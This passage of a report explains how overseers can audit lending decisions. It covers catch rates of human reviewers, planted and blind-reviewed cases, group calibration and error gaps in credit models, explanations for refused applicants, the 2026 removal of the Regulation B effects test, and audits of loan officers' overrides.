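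A single catch rate can also hide differences between kinds of error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of schoolwork with a mark of five out of ten. The work deserved either eight or two, and a list showed which answers were correct. When the five was too harsh, teachers' own marks were 22 per cent further from the fair mark if the five was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. When it was too generous, the label made no clear difference. An overseer of lending should therefore calculate separate catch rates for wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals.

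The rates may also differ between groups of applicants. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants are recent immigrants, and the original model is wrong about 400 of them and about 600 of the other 8,000. The officers correct 30 mistakes among the immigrants and 270 among the rest, but wrongly overturn 80 correct recommendations for immigrants and 100 for the rest. Review still reduces the total to 880 errors, but it raises the error rate for immigrants from 20 to 22.5 per cent while cutting it for other applicants from 7.5 to 5.4 per cent.

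### Planting wrong cases

It is rarely possible to calculate c and s from real override records, because nobody knows the right answer for every file. Planted cases, like the fictional threats in airport X-ray images, avoid this problem because their right answers are known. Airport screeners whose monthly detection rate falls below a set standard must retrain, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. A lender that plants invented applications should include some with wrong recommendations, to measure c, and some with right ones, to measure s. If all the recommendations were wrong, an officer could catch every mistake by rejecting them all. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI systems as overseers, also records whether each rejection names the actual error, which helps to separate detection from general suspicion.

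The planted mistakes should vary in how hard they are to spot. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave people work from a coding agent that contained either blatant or silent defects. It recorded how confident they felt, what they did to check, and whether they fixed the defect, which is the only one of the three that measures the catch rate.

Small tests give imprecise estimates of both rates. If officers catch 30 of 100 planted mistakes, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 40 per cent. If they wrongly change 10 of 500 correct recommendations, the true false override rate could be from 1.1 to 3.6 per cent. With a catch rate of 22 per cent and a false override rate of 3.6 per cent, c is only about six times s. At a 10 per cent error rate, c must be more than nine times s for review to help, so the test cannot establish that it does.

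Planting errors can also improve the performance it is meant to measure. Becker and colleagues had students search for rare letters on a screen and mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. The students got better at detecting targets on the ordinary trials, apparently because targets seemed more common. When they searched for two letters and the extra trials contained only one of them, detection of the other did not improve. Officers who often see planted income errors may likewise get better at spotting those but not at spotting a stranger's debt on the applicant's file. An overseer should plant several types of error and spread them across many files. Adding 100 planted errors to 2,000 files with a 3 per cent error rate raises the share of wrong recommendations to nearly 8 per cent, but adding them to 10,000 files raises it only to about 4 per cent.

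### Blind second reviews

A second reviewer can instead re-decide real files without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's decision. This covers mistakes that nobody thought to plant. Because overrides are scarce, the overseer should sample them more heavily and then weight the results to correct for it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI, uses such weights and hides from its annotators which system produced each decision.

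In the original example, the officers overrode 480 recommendations and accepted 9,520. Suppose the overseer samples half of the overrides and one in 20 of the acceptances. The second reviewers find that 150 of the 240 sampled overrides were right and that 35 of the 476 sampled acceptances were wrong. Each sampled override stands for two cases and each sampled acceptance for 20, so the officers caught 300 mistakes and missed 700, a catch rate of 30 per cent. Without this weighting, the catch rate would appear to be 81 per cent. The other 90 sampled overrides were wrong and stand for 180 of the 9,000 correct recommendations, a false override rate of 2 per cent.

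Second reviewers make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter most among the accepted files, which are numerous. If they misjudge 5 per cent of files, the estimate of missed mistakes rises from 700 to about 1,100. The overseer should therefore have several people judge some of the same files. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors to measure how far clinicians agree. But adding reviewers may not help if they share a bias. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, and pooling their answers did not remove the effect. In one condition, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and pooling more answers raised the miss rate.

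A lender that wants to drop human review altogether needs a larger audit. Lijo calculates that showing with 95 per cent confidence that a model's error rate is below 0.85 per cent takes 352 audited drafts with no mistakes.

Blind review works best where the file contains the answer, such as an income that the software has misread. It cannot show whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In sentencing, two careful judges may disagree without either being wrong, so researchers may learn more by withholding the risk score at random and comparing the results. An overseer cannot estimate c or s for a minister's one-off decision.

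## Examining a credit model that decides alone

When a lender has no reviewers, every model error becomes a wrong decision, so an overseer has to examine the model and the choices its builders made. Much of this work is rerunning the software on past applications, which is slow but doesn't depend on anyone remembering why they refused someone.

### What the model predicts, and from what

Most credit models estimate the chance that an applicant will default, and the lender has to define default. Suppose the lender defines it as falling 90 days behind within the first year of the loan. Someone who stops paying in month 14 of a five-year loan then counts as a good borrower, and the model will favour similar applicants. Before accepting that definition, an overseer should ask how many defaults come after the first year.

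The software may also set the amount, length and interest rate of the loan. In *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination*, Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) argue that these terms are decisions that need their own fairness tests, because lenders control them and they affect repayment. Before interest, a €10,000 loan costs about €417 a month over two years but €208 over four. If a lender has mostly given women the shorter loans, the higher payments may have caused some of their defaults, and a model trained on those records could overestimate the risk of lending to women. Majumdar and colleagues estimate what terms each borrower would have received as a member of the other group, then whether those terms would have changed the outcome. Their method assumes that the data include every common cause of the terms and the outcome, which an overseer usually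 can't confirm.

The overseer should check whether the lender would have each input at the time of application. A count of payment reminders can make a model look excellent in testing, because lenders send reminders to borrowers who have already missed payments, but it is useless for assessing a new applicant.

The overseer should also ask what else an input reveals. Removing gender from the data still leaves other information that differs between men and women. The *ECOA Regulation B Comment* (2025) from the Lawyers' Committee, a US civil rights group, describes neutral-looking rules that once shut women out of credit. Some lenders required a telephone listing in the applicant's own name, although a married couple's number was customarily listed under the husband's. Others discounted income from part-time work. A model can reproduce the effect of such rules even if no one wrote them into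 it.

### Testing on applicants the model has not seen

Developers normally train a model on some past loans and test it on others. Splitting the loans at random makes the test weak, because both sets come from the same economic conditions. Training on loans from 2021 to 2023 and testing on loans from 2024 is closer to how the lender will use the model.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a large US online platform whose software approved and priced personal loans without human intervention. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same inputs. When comparing a borrower who defaulted with one who repaid, the substitute ranked the defaulter as riskier 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Even a model trained on thousands of loans can therefore leave much uncertainty about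 each applicant.

Such tests cover only people who got a loan, so good results for them are weak evidence about applicants below the cut-off. The lender can buy credit bureau records showing how refused applicants repaid other lenders, although people who found no loan anywhere will still be missing. It can also approve a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose it lends to 500 of them and 400 repay. The true repayment rate among refused applicants is then probably between 76 and 83 per cent. If each default costs €8,000 and each repaid loan earns €1,000, the lender loses €400,000 overall. Trial loans a tenth of the usual size would cost about €40,000, but smaller loans are easier to repay, so the applicants would look safer than they are.

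### Comparing groups

A model is calibrated if its estimates match what happens. For example, about 100 of every 1,000 borrowers with an estimated risk of 10 per cent should default. A model can pass this test overall and fail it for particular groups. The substitute model built by Coots and colleagues, which used neither race nor gender, underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's. The platform's prices followed the same pattern. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. Adding race and gender to the model corrected the group errors but raised its ranking score only from 66.5 to 66.7 per cent, so an overseer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the problem.

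The researchers also compared the platform's annual returns on 79,251 loans from 2019, reasoning that correctly priced loans should earn about the same return from every group. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent, against 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3 per cent and loans to women 9.1 per cent. Black borrowers and men were therefore getting relatively cheap credit for their risk. The platform had not aimed for lower returns from either group, and differences in how people shopped for loans did not seem to explain the gaps.

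An overseer can run this test with little more than repayment records and borrowers' demographics. Here the researchers had to infer race and gender from names and locations, which may understate racial gaps. The test also can't detect unfair refusals. A lender could turn away minority applicants at random, price the remaining loans correctly and earn the same return from every group.

Error rates are a separate problem, because they can differ between groups even when every risk estimate is right. Take two groups of 1,000 applicants. In group A, 800 people have a 5 per cent risk of default and 200 have a 20 per cent risk. In group B, 400 have the lower risk and 600 the higher. The lender refuses everyone with a 20 per cent risk. It turns away 160 of the 920 people in group A who would have repaid, or 17 per cent, and 480 of the 860 in group B, or 56 per cent. Better data might narrow the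 gap, for example if rent records showed which of the 600 would repay.

The most common check is a simpler comparison of approval rates. The lender approves 80 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.5. A low ratio may reflect real differences in creditworthiness, as Coots and colleagues point out, and in this example it does. A low ratio is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove discrimination.

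### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Different models can predict default about equally well and still approve different people. Suppose a lender trains 200 versions with different inputs and settings. The most accurate ranks borrowers correctly 70 per cent of the time and approves group B at 0.6 times the rate of group A. Another version scores 69.9 per cent with a ratio of 0.75, so the lender could choose it and lose almost no accuracy. The overseer should ask to see all the candidates, because a report on the chosen model alone will not include the alternatives. The lender should also repeat the comparison on fresh data, since the version that looks best out of 200 may have a higher ratio only by chance.

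The search uses group membership to compare models, not to score applicants. Adding race and gender to the platform's model would have corrected its calibration, but Coots and colleagues note that US law forbids this. They estimate that it would also have cut the approval rate for Black applicants by three percentage points. Raising the approval ratio and fixing the calibration could therefore mean changing the model in opposite ways. The overseer needs to know which aim the lender chose and who chose it.

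### Who sets the cut-off

People choose the cut-off that the software applies. If a default costs €8,000 and a repaid loan earns €1,000, the lender breaks even on applicants with a one in nine chance of default, or about 11 per cent. Suppose its managers set the cut-off at 8 per cent, and 3,000 applicants with an average risk of 9.5 per cent fall between that cut-off and the break-even point. The lender gives up an expected profit of €435,000 and refuses about 2,715 people who would have repaid.

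Managers may have good reasons for this, such as limited capital or doubts about the model. The overseer should ask for those reasons in writing. The overseer should also check which groups the 3,000 applicants belong to, because a cautious cut-off can create a gap in approvals between groups that a different cut-off would avoid. When an outside company supplies the score, as SCHUFA does, the overseer may need records from both companies.

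### Monitoring after launch

A model can become less accurate when the economy or the mix of applicants changes. One common check, the population stability index, compares current applicants with those in the original test. Suppose 20 per cent of the original applicants fell into the riskiest score band, 50 per cent into the middle and 30 per cent into the safest, and the shares are now 30, 50 and 20 per cent. For each band, the analyst multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then adds the results:

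0.1 × ln(0.3/0.2) + 0 − 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.08

Analysts often treat anything below 0.1 as stable, which seems generous when the riskiest band has grown by half.

The index does not measure whether the model's estimates are still right. With a one-year definition of default, the lender has to wait until next January for full results on this January's loans. In the meantime, it should track early missed payments, both overall and by group. The overseer should find out who receives a warning and whether that person can switch the model off. A lender that retrains the model should repeat the earlier tests.

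### Giving a refused applicant reasons

An individual applicant learns nothing from these tests. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to send an adverse action notice, usually within 30 days. The lender must give its specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It cannot simply reply that the score was too low. Lenders usually choose these reasons from a list of standard phrases, called reason codes, such as "length of credit history".

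With a scorecard, the lender can find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points with other people's. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts comparison with applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with all applicants. Suppose a woman scores 530 points and the cut-off is 600. The table shows how far she falls short of each average. A negative number means she did better than that average.

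| Factor | Her points | Shortfall against narrowly approved applicants | Shortfall against all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 130 | 20 | 40 |
| Card balances as a share of limits | 70 | 50 | 55 |
| Length of credit history | 90 | 15 | 60 |
| Time in current job | 100 | 10 | 15 |
| Recent credit applications | 140 | −15 | −10 |
| Total | 530 | 80 | 160 |

With the first comparison, the main reason for the refusal is her card balances, and with the second it is her short credit history. The choice of comparison matters because she can pay off a card this month but can only wait for her credit history to lengthen. If lower balances would earn her another 75 points, paying down her cards would be enough to get the loan, but the lender does not have to tell her that.

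### Two explanations of the same refusal

A complex model has no table of points, so the lender needs a post hoc explanation to find the reasons for a refusal. One widely used method, SHAP, can start from a typical approved applicant and switch that person's details to the refused applicant's one by one, in every possible order. Each detail's contribution is the average change in the model's estimate, across all the orders, when that detail is switched.

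Suppose the same woman applies to a lender that refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 18 per cent. The typical approved applicant has a risk of 4 per cent. High card balances, a missed payment, or both add 12 percentage points, and a short credit history adds 5. She has all three, so the model estimates her risk at 21 per cent and the software refuses her.

SHAP splits the 12 points equally between the balances and the missed payment, because each comes before the other in half of the orders. Each gets six points and the credit history gets five, so the lender would list the balances and the missed payment first.

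Another method changes one factor at a time and checks whether the decision changes. Lowering only her balances would leave her risk at 21 per cent, because the missed payment would still add the full 12 points. Removing only the missed payment would make no difference either. A longer credit history would reduce her risk to 16 per cent and get her the loan, so this method identifies credit history as the only reason.

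Both methods describe the model correctly. But if the lender gives her the SHAP reasons and she pays off her cards, the software will refuse her again next month. An overseer can check for this by sampling refusals, improving the factor listed first on each notice, and counting how many decisions change. The lender should also disclose which typical applicant it uses for comparison, since a different one could produce different reasons.

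Accurate reasons may still be harder for some groups to act on. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, used mortgage data to calculate which changes would get each refused applicant approved with the least effort. Refused women needed larger changes than refused men, even when the model met standard tests of fairness in approvals and errors. Penalising this gap during training cut it by more than half, with modest effects on prediction. Another version, which allowed for knock-on effects such as a higher income reducing an applicant's debt ratio, cut the gap by over 90 per cent but increased the lender's expected losses. The results depend on the weights attached to each change, and there is no obvious way to weigh a higher income against a lower debt.

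### Rights to an explanation in Europe

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of the refused Austrian phone customer (C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). It held that the GDPR requires a company that makes a fully automated decision about someone to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

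The court suggested showing how different data would have changed the result. For the woman refused by the complex model, this could reveal the importance of her credit history, which a SHAP ranking would put third. The words "actually applied" may also cause difficulty for lenders whose post hoc explanations only approximate their models.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets. The court held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. It also held that Austria could not keep a law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An overseer may therefore see parts of a model that the customer does not.

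Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets people ask a bank, or any other organisation using a high-risk system, to explain a decision based on the system's output if it has a significant adverse effect on them. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 omits the GDPR's condition that the decision be fully automated, so it could help applicants whose files a clerk has reviewed. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It is unclear how far applicants can rely on Article 86 before December 2027, because it depends on the definition of a high-risk system and the 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules.

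### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The reasons a lender gives an applicant for refusing her don't show whether its model refuses women more often than men. From 1977 until 2026, Regulation B gave US lenders a legal reason to check, because it contained an "effects test", also known as disparate impact. Under this test, a neutral practice that fell more heavily on a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The lender's defence was that the practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well.

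The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which was published in the Federal Register on 22 April 2026 (91 FR 21620) and took effect on 21 July. Neutral criteria now break the rule only if they act as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on that ground. The CFPB also deleted a passage warning that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could fail the effects test. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, confirms in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that creditors must still send adverse action notices.

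The CFPB argues mainly from the Act's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws that refer to the consequences of an action, whereas the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original rule, relied on congressional committee reports instead of the text. The CFPB also argues that fear of liability pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race, which may be unconstitutional, and makes it harder to use AI models that could expand access to credit.

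Opponents told the CFPB that Congress took the phrase "on the basis of" from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 Supreme Court decision that established disparate impact. They noted that Congress had rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court has also accepted disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that does not mention effects. The CFPB replied that this section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless unless such claims existed, and that the credit law has no similar exemption.

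The legal question looks fairly close, and the Supreme Court has never decided it. The CFPB's evidence on the practical consequences is weaker. It expects lenders to save money on testing models and evaluating alternatives, but had no data to estimate how much. It also acknowledged that the change might weaken consumers' legal protection and affect some people's access to credit.

Other laws still require many lenders to consider the effects of their credit decisions. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The federal housing department has proposed repealing its regulation on disparate-impact claims under the Act, but NCLC says those claims remain available. State laws may cover credit cards, car loans and personal loans. New York's financial regulator, for example, has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful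 there. These laws restrict a lender least if it offers only personal loans in a state without such a rule.

Two lawsuits challenge the change. Two non-profits and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first in Washington, DC, in May 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). BLDS provides statistical analysis to financial institutions and SolasAI develops software, so both may have a commercial interest in lenders continuing to test their models. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 and expects the loser to appeal. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts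 community development corporations filed the second suit on 29 October 2026. The National Consumer Law Center is helping to represent them.

### Looking for intent instead of outcomes

Under the effects test, a federal investigator could start with a gap in approval rates, ask the lender to justify it and look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. The new rule requires evidence of purpose, such as an email explaining why a manager wanted to use postcodes. Svea Ekonomi's open use of gender would still be unlawful in the United States. But developers who give software hundreds of neutral inputs and train it only to predict default may not have intended any difference between groups. Coots and colleagues thought that price gaps like the platform's could amount to unlawful disparate impact, but the errors behind those gaps can occur even when no one was negligent.

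The change could also discourage lenders from testing their models for racial gaps in approvals. If a lender finds a gap and keeps its model, someone might later cite the test as evidence of intent, a record the lender could have avoided by not testing. Commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance, but it declined to add this to the rule.

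Lenders will continue some testing for commercial reasons. A lender that overestimates women's risk may lose good customers to competitors, so it has an incentive to check calibration by group. But it has no such incentive to help the 480 people in group B who would have repaid, because its estimate of a 20 per cent risk was correct and, at €8,000 a default, it would lose money by lending to everyone in that band.

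## Auditing loan officers who can override a score

Lending is a good place to measure what a person adds to a model. Lenders can give similar applications to software, to a loan officer, or to an officer who sees the software's score, and they eventually learn which borrowers repaid. Experiments with these arrangements suggest that officers improve on a model mainly when they have information the model lacks and no incentive to misuse their discretion. An overseer auditing overrides therefore needs to check both the officers' information and their incentives.

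### Replacing the officer with software

One of the ten largest US car lenders introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and then assigned each application at random to the software or to a human underwriter, who decides whether to lend and on what terms. About two million applications led to roughly 140,000 loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the software's loans were 10.2 per cent more profitable than the underwriters' and 6.8 per cent less likely to default. The underwriters' loans earned 26.4 per cent of the amount lent, and the software's earned 2.7 percentage points more, or $540 on a $20,000 loan.

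The software used a simple regression equation that weighted each risk factor, while the underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into tiers with set interest rates, according to Jansen and colleagues. Some of the software's extra profit came from charging borrowers interest rates that were 0.44 percentage points higher on average. About four in ten loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers had to estimate part of their profit. Among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term fell within the data, the software's advantage was similar, at 2.5 points. Because of selective labels, the experiment cannot show which method wrongly refused more people.

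The experiment also took place in a fairly stable economy. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examined US car loans before and after the start of the pandemic. Lenders had not randomised these applications, so Khoei looked for credit scores at which lenders began to automate far more decisions. Suppose software decides most applications from people who score 720 but few from people who score 719. The two groups are nearly identical, so any gap in later defaults probably comes from the method of underwriting. Khoei found no significant gap before the pandemic, but automated loans defaulted more often after it began.

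Underwriters had responded to the crisis by making smaller, shorter loans and lending less against each car. Khoei suggests that they also anticipated layoffs in the worst-hit industries and distrusted credit scores that payment holidays had inflated. Interest rates on automated loans also rose, which may explain some of the extra defaults. Lenders switched to automation at fairly high scores, so for riskier borrowers Khoei compared whole lenders instead. Fully automated lenders did worse than those that also used people, especially with low-income borrowers. This evidence is weaker because the lenders may have differed in other ways.

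During the pandemic, lenders with underwriters sent them only modestly more applications, because existing staff were busy and hiring was slow. An overseer could therefore ask how many applications a lender's staff could take over next week if its model failed.

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, also think that people do more in automated lending than correct single recommendations. The researchers, based in Germany, used documents, round tables and expert interviews to map how consumer credit decisions are made. They add handling special cases to the recognised roles of a human in the loop, and argue for a broader view of how people make the process resilient. They also warn that people's skills can fade as software takes over. Their study did not measure how well anyone performed these roles. A manager who lowers a cut-off can change more decisions than a loan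 officer does in a year, and the researchers count anyone who significantly affects decisions during the system's life, including those who design and revise it. This suggests looking beyond the loan officer.

### What the officer knows

Suppliers that let business customers pay later are also lenders. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, whose model scores such customers and recommends how much credit to give each one. They gave a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers an on-screen slider for adjusting the recommendation. Departures from the model grew 18 per cent more among suppliers with the slider, and their customers' payment records and credit scores also improved more.

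The improvement in credit risk came only from very opaque customers, meaning private companies with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For customers with more information available to the model, the slider made no clear difference. Suppliers without the slider could still ignore the recommendation, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. It was also too short to show long-run effects. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

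At one Chinese lender, software analyses more than 20,000 variables, then an officer talks to the borrower online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. These conversations give officers a regular chance to learn information that the model didn't have. Software decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, but the company brought officers back, partly because a new cap on interest rates stopped it from charging risky borrowers more.

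Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, examined 18,490 small-business loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. In 61 per cent of them, the officer had overridden the software's recommendation to refuse. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, against an estimated 12,109 if the company had followed the software, but the officers reduced profit on 43 per cent of the loans. They added more profit when their notes mentioned relatives who would help with repayment, or explained a lawsuit or an odd cash flow. Each was associated with an extra 0.4 to 0.5 per cent of the amount borrowed.

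The average gain is less certain than those comparisons. The officers approved credit lines that were 27 per cent larger than the software recommended but earned only 9 per cent more, so much of the gain may have come from lending more. Chen and colleagues also had to assume that borrowers would have been equally likely to default on the software's terms. Profit is also a poor guide to whether borrowers could afford their loans, because the company's default losses were low partly due to its debt collection, which could include pressuring borrowers through their relatives and business associates.

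A reviewer may also assess risk more accurately than the model from the same information. LendingClub, a US online lender, randomly selected some borrowers for staff to verify. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) compared these borrowers with unverified borrowers who had identical credit profiles, using applications from 2007 to 2020. The verified borrowers paid higher interest rates, and the increases helped predict default even after accounting for the software's estimate. Higher rates can themselves cause defaults, so the researchers used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to separate that effect from staff's ability to identify risk. They concluded that staff had mostly spotted real risk.

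They think the staff may also have been overcautious. LendingClub seems to have verified some borrowers for specific reasons rather than at random, so the result depends on how well the matching worked. Even if the staff were right, two people who looked identical on paper paid different rates because someone had checked only one of them.

Extra knowledge helps only if officers disagree with the model in the right cases. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment on loan applications that varied how much information evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. People and algorithm together outperformed either alone, though the size of the benefit differed across the four conditions. Evaluators who reasoned differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more, but this did not improve their decisions. They did better when they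 noticed that the algorithm's reasons conflicted with its recommendation, for example if it recommended refusal but highlighted a steady job and a clean payment record.

In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said the gains came from a small number of corrections and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Wrongful refusals fell without a significant rise in bad approvals. The algorithm was already very accurate, so a lender with a weaker model might need more overrides.

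Officers can also give what they know the wrong weight. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes demand-forecasting experiments in which Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people tend to give their own judgement a constant weight, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced this tendency. A loan officer who knows that the model has already counted a low income is less likely to count it again.

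When loan officers have no information beyond what the model uses, they may decide better if they see a less detailed score. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan specialists to judge simplified versions of real applications, paying a ten-cent bonus for each correct decision. Some saw no AI output, some saw an estimated probability, and others saw only whether the applicant's score was above 30, 50 or 70 per cent. The 50 per cent signal worked best. Specialists who saw it were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the probability and 6 points more accurate than those with no AI.

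The researchers had predicted this, because the bonus was the same for approving a good loan as for refusing a bad one, so anyone relying on the AI alone should have approved applicants above 50 per cent. But the specialists had no useful information beyond the AI's, whereas an officer with a payslip that the model did not use might need to know whether the applicant missed the cut-off by one point or by 30.

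### What the officer gains from an override

Good information doesn't help a lender much if its officers gain from ignoring it. The US car lender required an exception and a higher interest rate when a high-risk borrower's loan exceeded 125 per cent of the car's value. Its underwriters competed with other lenders for dealers' business, so they had a reason to offer risky borrowers a good price just under the limit. Jansen and colleagues found that loans in that range performed especially badly when people had approved them. After three years, their default rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of the software's loans in the same range. An overseer can look for this pattern by plotting officers' approvals around each internal limit and comparing them with the software's.

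At the Chinese lender, officers added less profit, by about 1 per cent of the amount borrowed, when they came from the same hometown as the borrower. They also did worse, by about 0.7 per cent, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. The company encouraged this rivalry by showing approvals in real time on a large screen. In July 2024, it began to base half of each officer's evaluation on the default rate of recent loans. Chen and colleagues found that hometown ties then did less damage and information about family support became more valuable, but pressure from colleagues did more harm. Rewarding officers for fewer defaults could also make them refuse good applicants.

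Some overrides serve a goal that isn't part of the model. When suppliers in the Credit2B experiment faced strong competition for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more sales. Costello and colleagues think these suppliers may have accepted the risk deliberately. An auditor who looks only at late payments would count these decisions as mistakes, which is one reason to record the reason for each override.

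### Cases that are hard for different reasons

At the car lender, it would have been a mistake to let software decide the easy applications and send the hard ones to people. Underwriters matched the software on simple, low-risk loans but did worse than it on risky and complex ones, where past data made default harder to predict. The Chinese officers had similar trouble with borrowers who already owed money to other institutions. Their contribution on those loans was lower by about 1.5 per cent of the amount borrowed. They also did slightly worse in the busiest hours of the day and around holidays.

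Discretion helped with the opaque companies in the Credit2B experiment, even though they were hard cases too. A likely explanation is that a borrower with six debts gives the model many numbers to combine, which software does well, while a company with no public accounts gives it little data. A person can fill that gap only with information the model lacks. Officers at the Chinese lender interviewed each borrower, and suppliers may know their customers, but US car lenders usually receive applications electronically from a dealer.

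Explanations from the software can help loan officers use a lot of data without being overwhelmed. In a field experiment at a large Asian microlender, Lu and Zhang found in *1 + 1 > 2?* that evaluators made better decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both a large amount of information and the software's explanations.

### What to record

An audit of overrides starts with the lender's log. For each application, the log should contain the score, the cut-off in force that day, the recommendation, the final decision, the reason for it and the officer's name. It should also include the recommended and final loan terms, because an officer can follow a recommendation to approve and still charge one borrower more than another.

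The software should save every score it produces, not only the last one. Jansen and colleagues note that loan officers have incentives to manipulate the data behind a score to get applications approved. Suppose an applicant scores 540 against a cut-off of 550, and the officer raises the stated income from €2,900 to €3,200 and runs the model again. The score rises to 556, and the officer approves the loan. If the lender keeps only the final score, the approval looks like agreement with the model. The change may be an honest correction, but the auditor should be able to see it and ask for the payslip.

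An officer's reason for an override should be something another person can check, such as "signed contract for a new job, page 4 of the file" rather than "strong applicant". The Chinese lender required its officers to explain their decisions, so researchers could tell when family support or a lawsuit had mattered. But privacy rules prevented it from keeping information about refused applications. Where such rules apply, an overseer has to examine refusals before the lender deletes the records.

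The log should also show which applications reached an officer and why. Some lenders refer only the cases in which the model is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) warns that these may come disproportionately from groups with little past lending data. Suppose a lender refers 100 applicants from one group and 250 from another of the same size. If its officers treat both groups alike and refuse a tenth of each, they refuse 10 people from the first group and 25 from the second. Referred applicants may also wait longer, and their result depends more on which officer they get.

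Sargeant and colleagues argue that hiding uncertain predictions from loan officers carries more legal risk under Britain's Equality Act than showing the predictions with a warning. Their legal analysis concerns a hypothetical lender, and they say it is unclear whether warnings would improve decisions.

### Separating the two kinds of override

The auditor should count approvals below the cut-off separately from refusals above it. In the example below, officers review every application from two groups of 1,000 people each. The model recommends approving 600 people in each group, so the recommended approval rates are equal.

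| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends approval | 600 | 600 |
| Officers approve below the cut-off | 40 of 400 (10%) | 12 of 400 (3%) |
| Officers refuse above the cut-off | 20 of 600 (3.3%) | 48 of 600 (8%) |
| Total overrides | 60 | 60 |
| Final approvals | 620 | 564 |

Officers override 6 per cent of recommendations in each group, so comparing overall rates shows no difference. But most overrides turn refusals into approvals in group A and approvals into refusals in group B. The officers have created a gap of 56 approvals that a test of the model alone would miss. With samples this large, chance would produce a difference this big in either type of override less than once in 1,000 audits.

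The difference in approvals below the cut-off may still have an innocent explanation. Suppose 200 of group A's low scorers missed the cut-off by fewer than 20 points, but only 60 of group B's did. If officers approve one in five of these near misses and nobody further down, they approve 40 people from group A and 12 from group B, which would explain the whole difference. The auditor should therefore compare applicants with similar scores before drawing conclusions, and do the same for refusals above the cut-off.

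If a gap remains, the auditor should next read the files. The auditor might find 30 applicants in each group whose payslips showed more income than the software had recorded, and check how many in each group got the loan. The auditor should also read files without an override, because some officers may phone group A applicants to ask for a missing document but let the software's refusal stand for group B. The log would show no override for those group B applicants.

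### Comparing officers

Suppose ten officers made these decisions, and each reviewed 60 group B applicants above the cut-off. One officer refused 21 of them and the other nine refused three each. Without that officer, the refusal rate for group B would be 5 per cent instead of 8, much closer to group A's 3.3 per cent. The lender should examine that officer's files first. If all ten had refused about five each, the cause would more likely be the lender's guidelines, training or targets.

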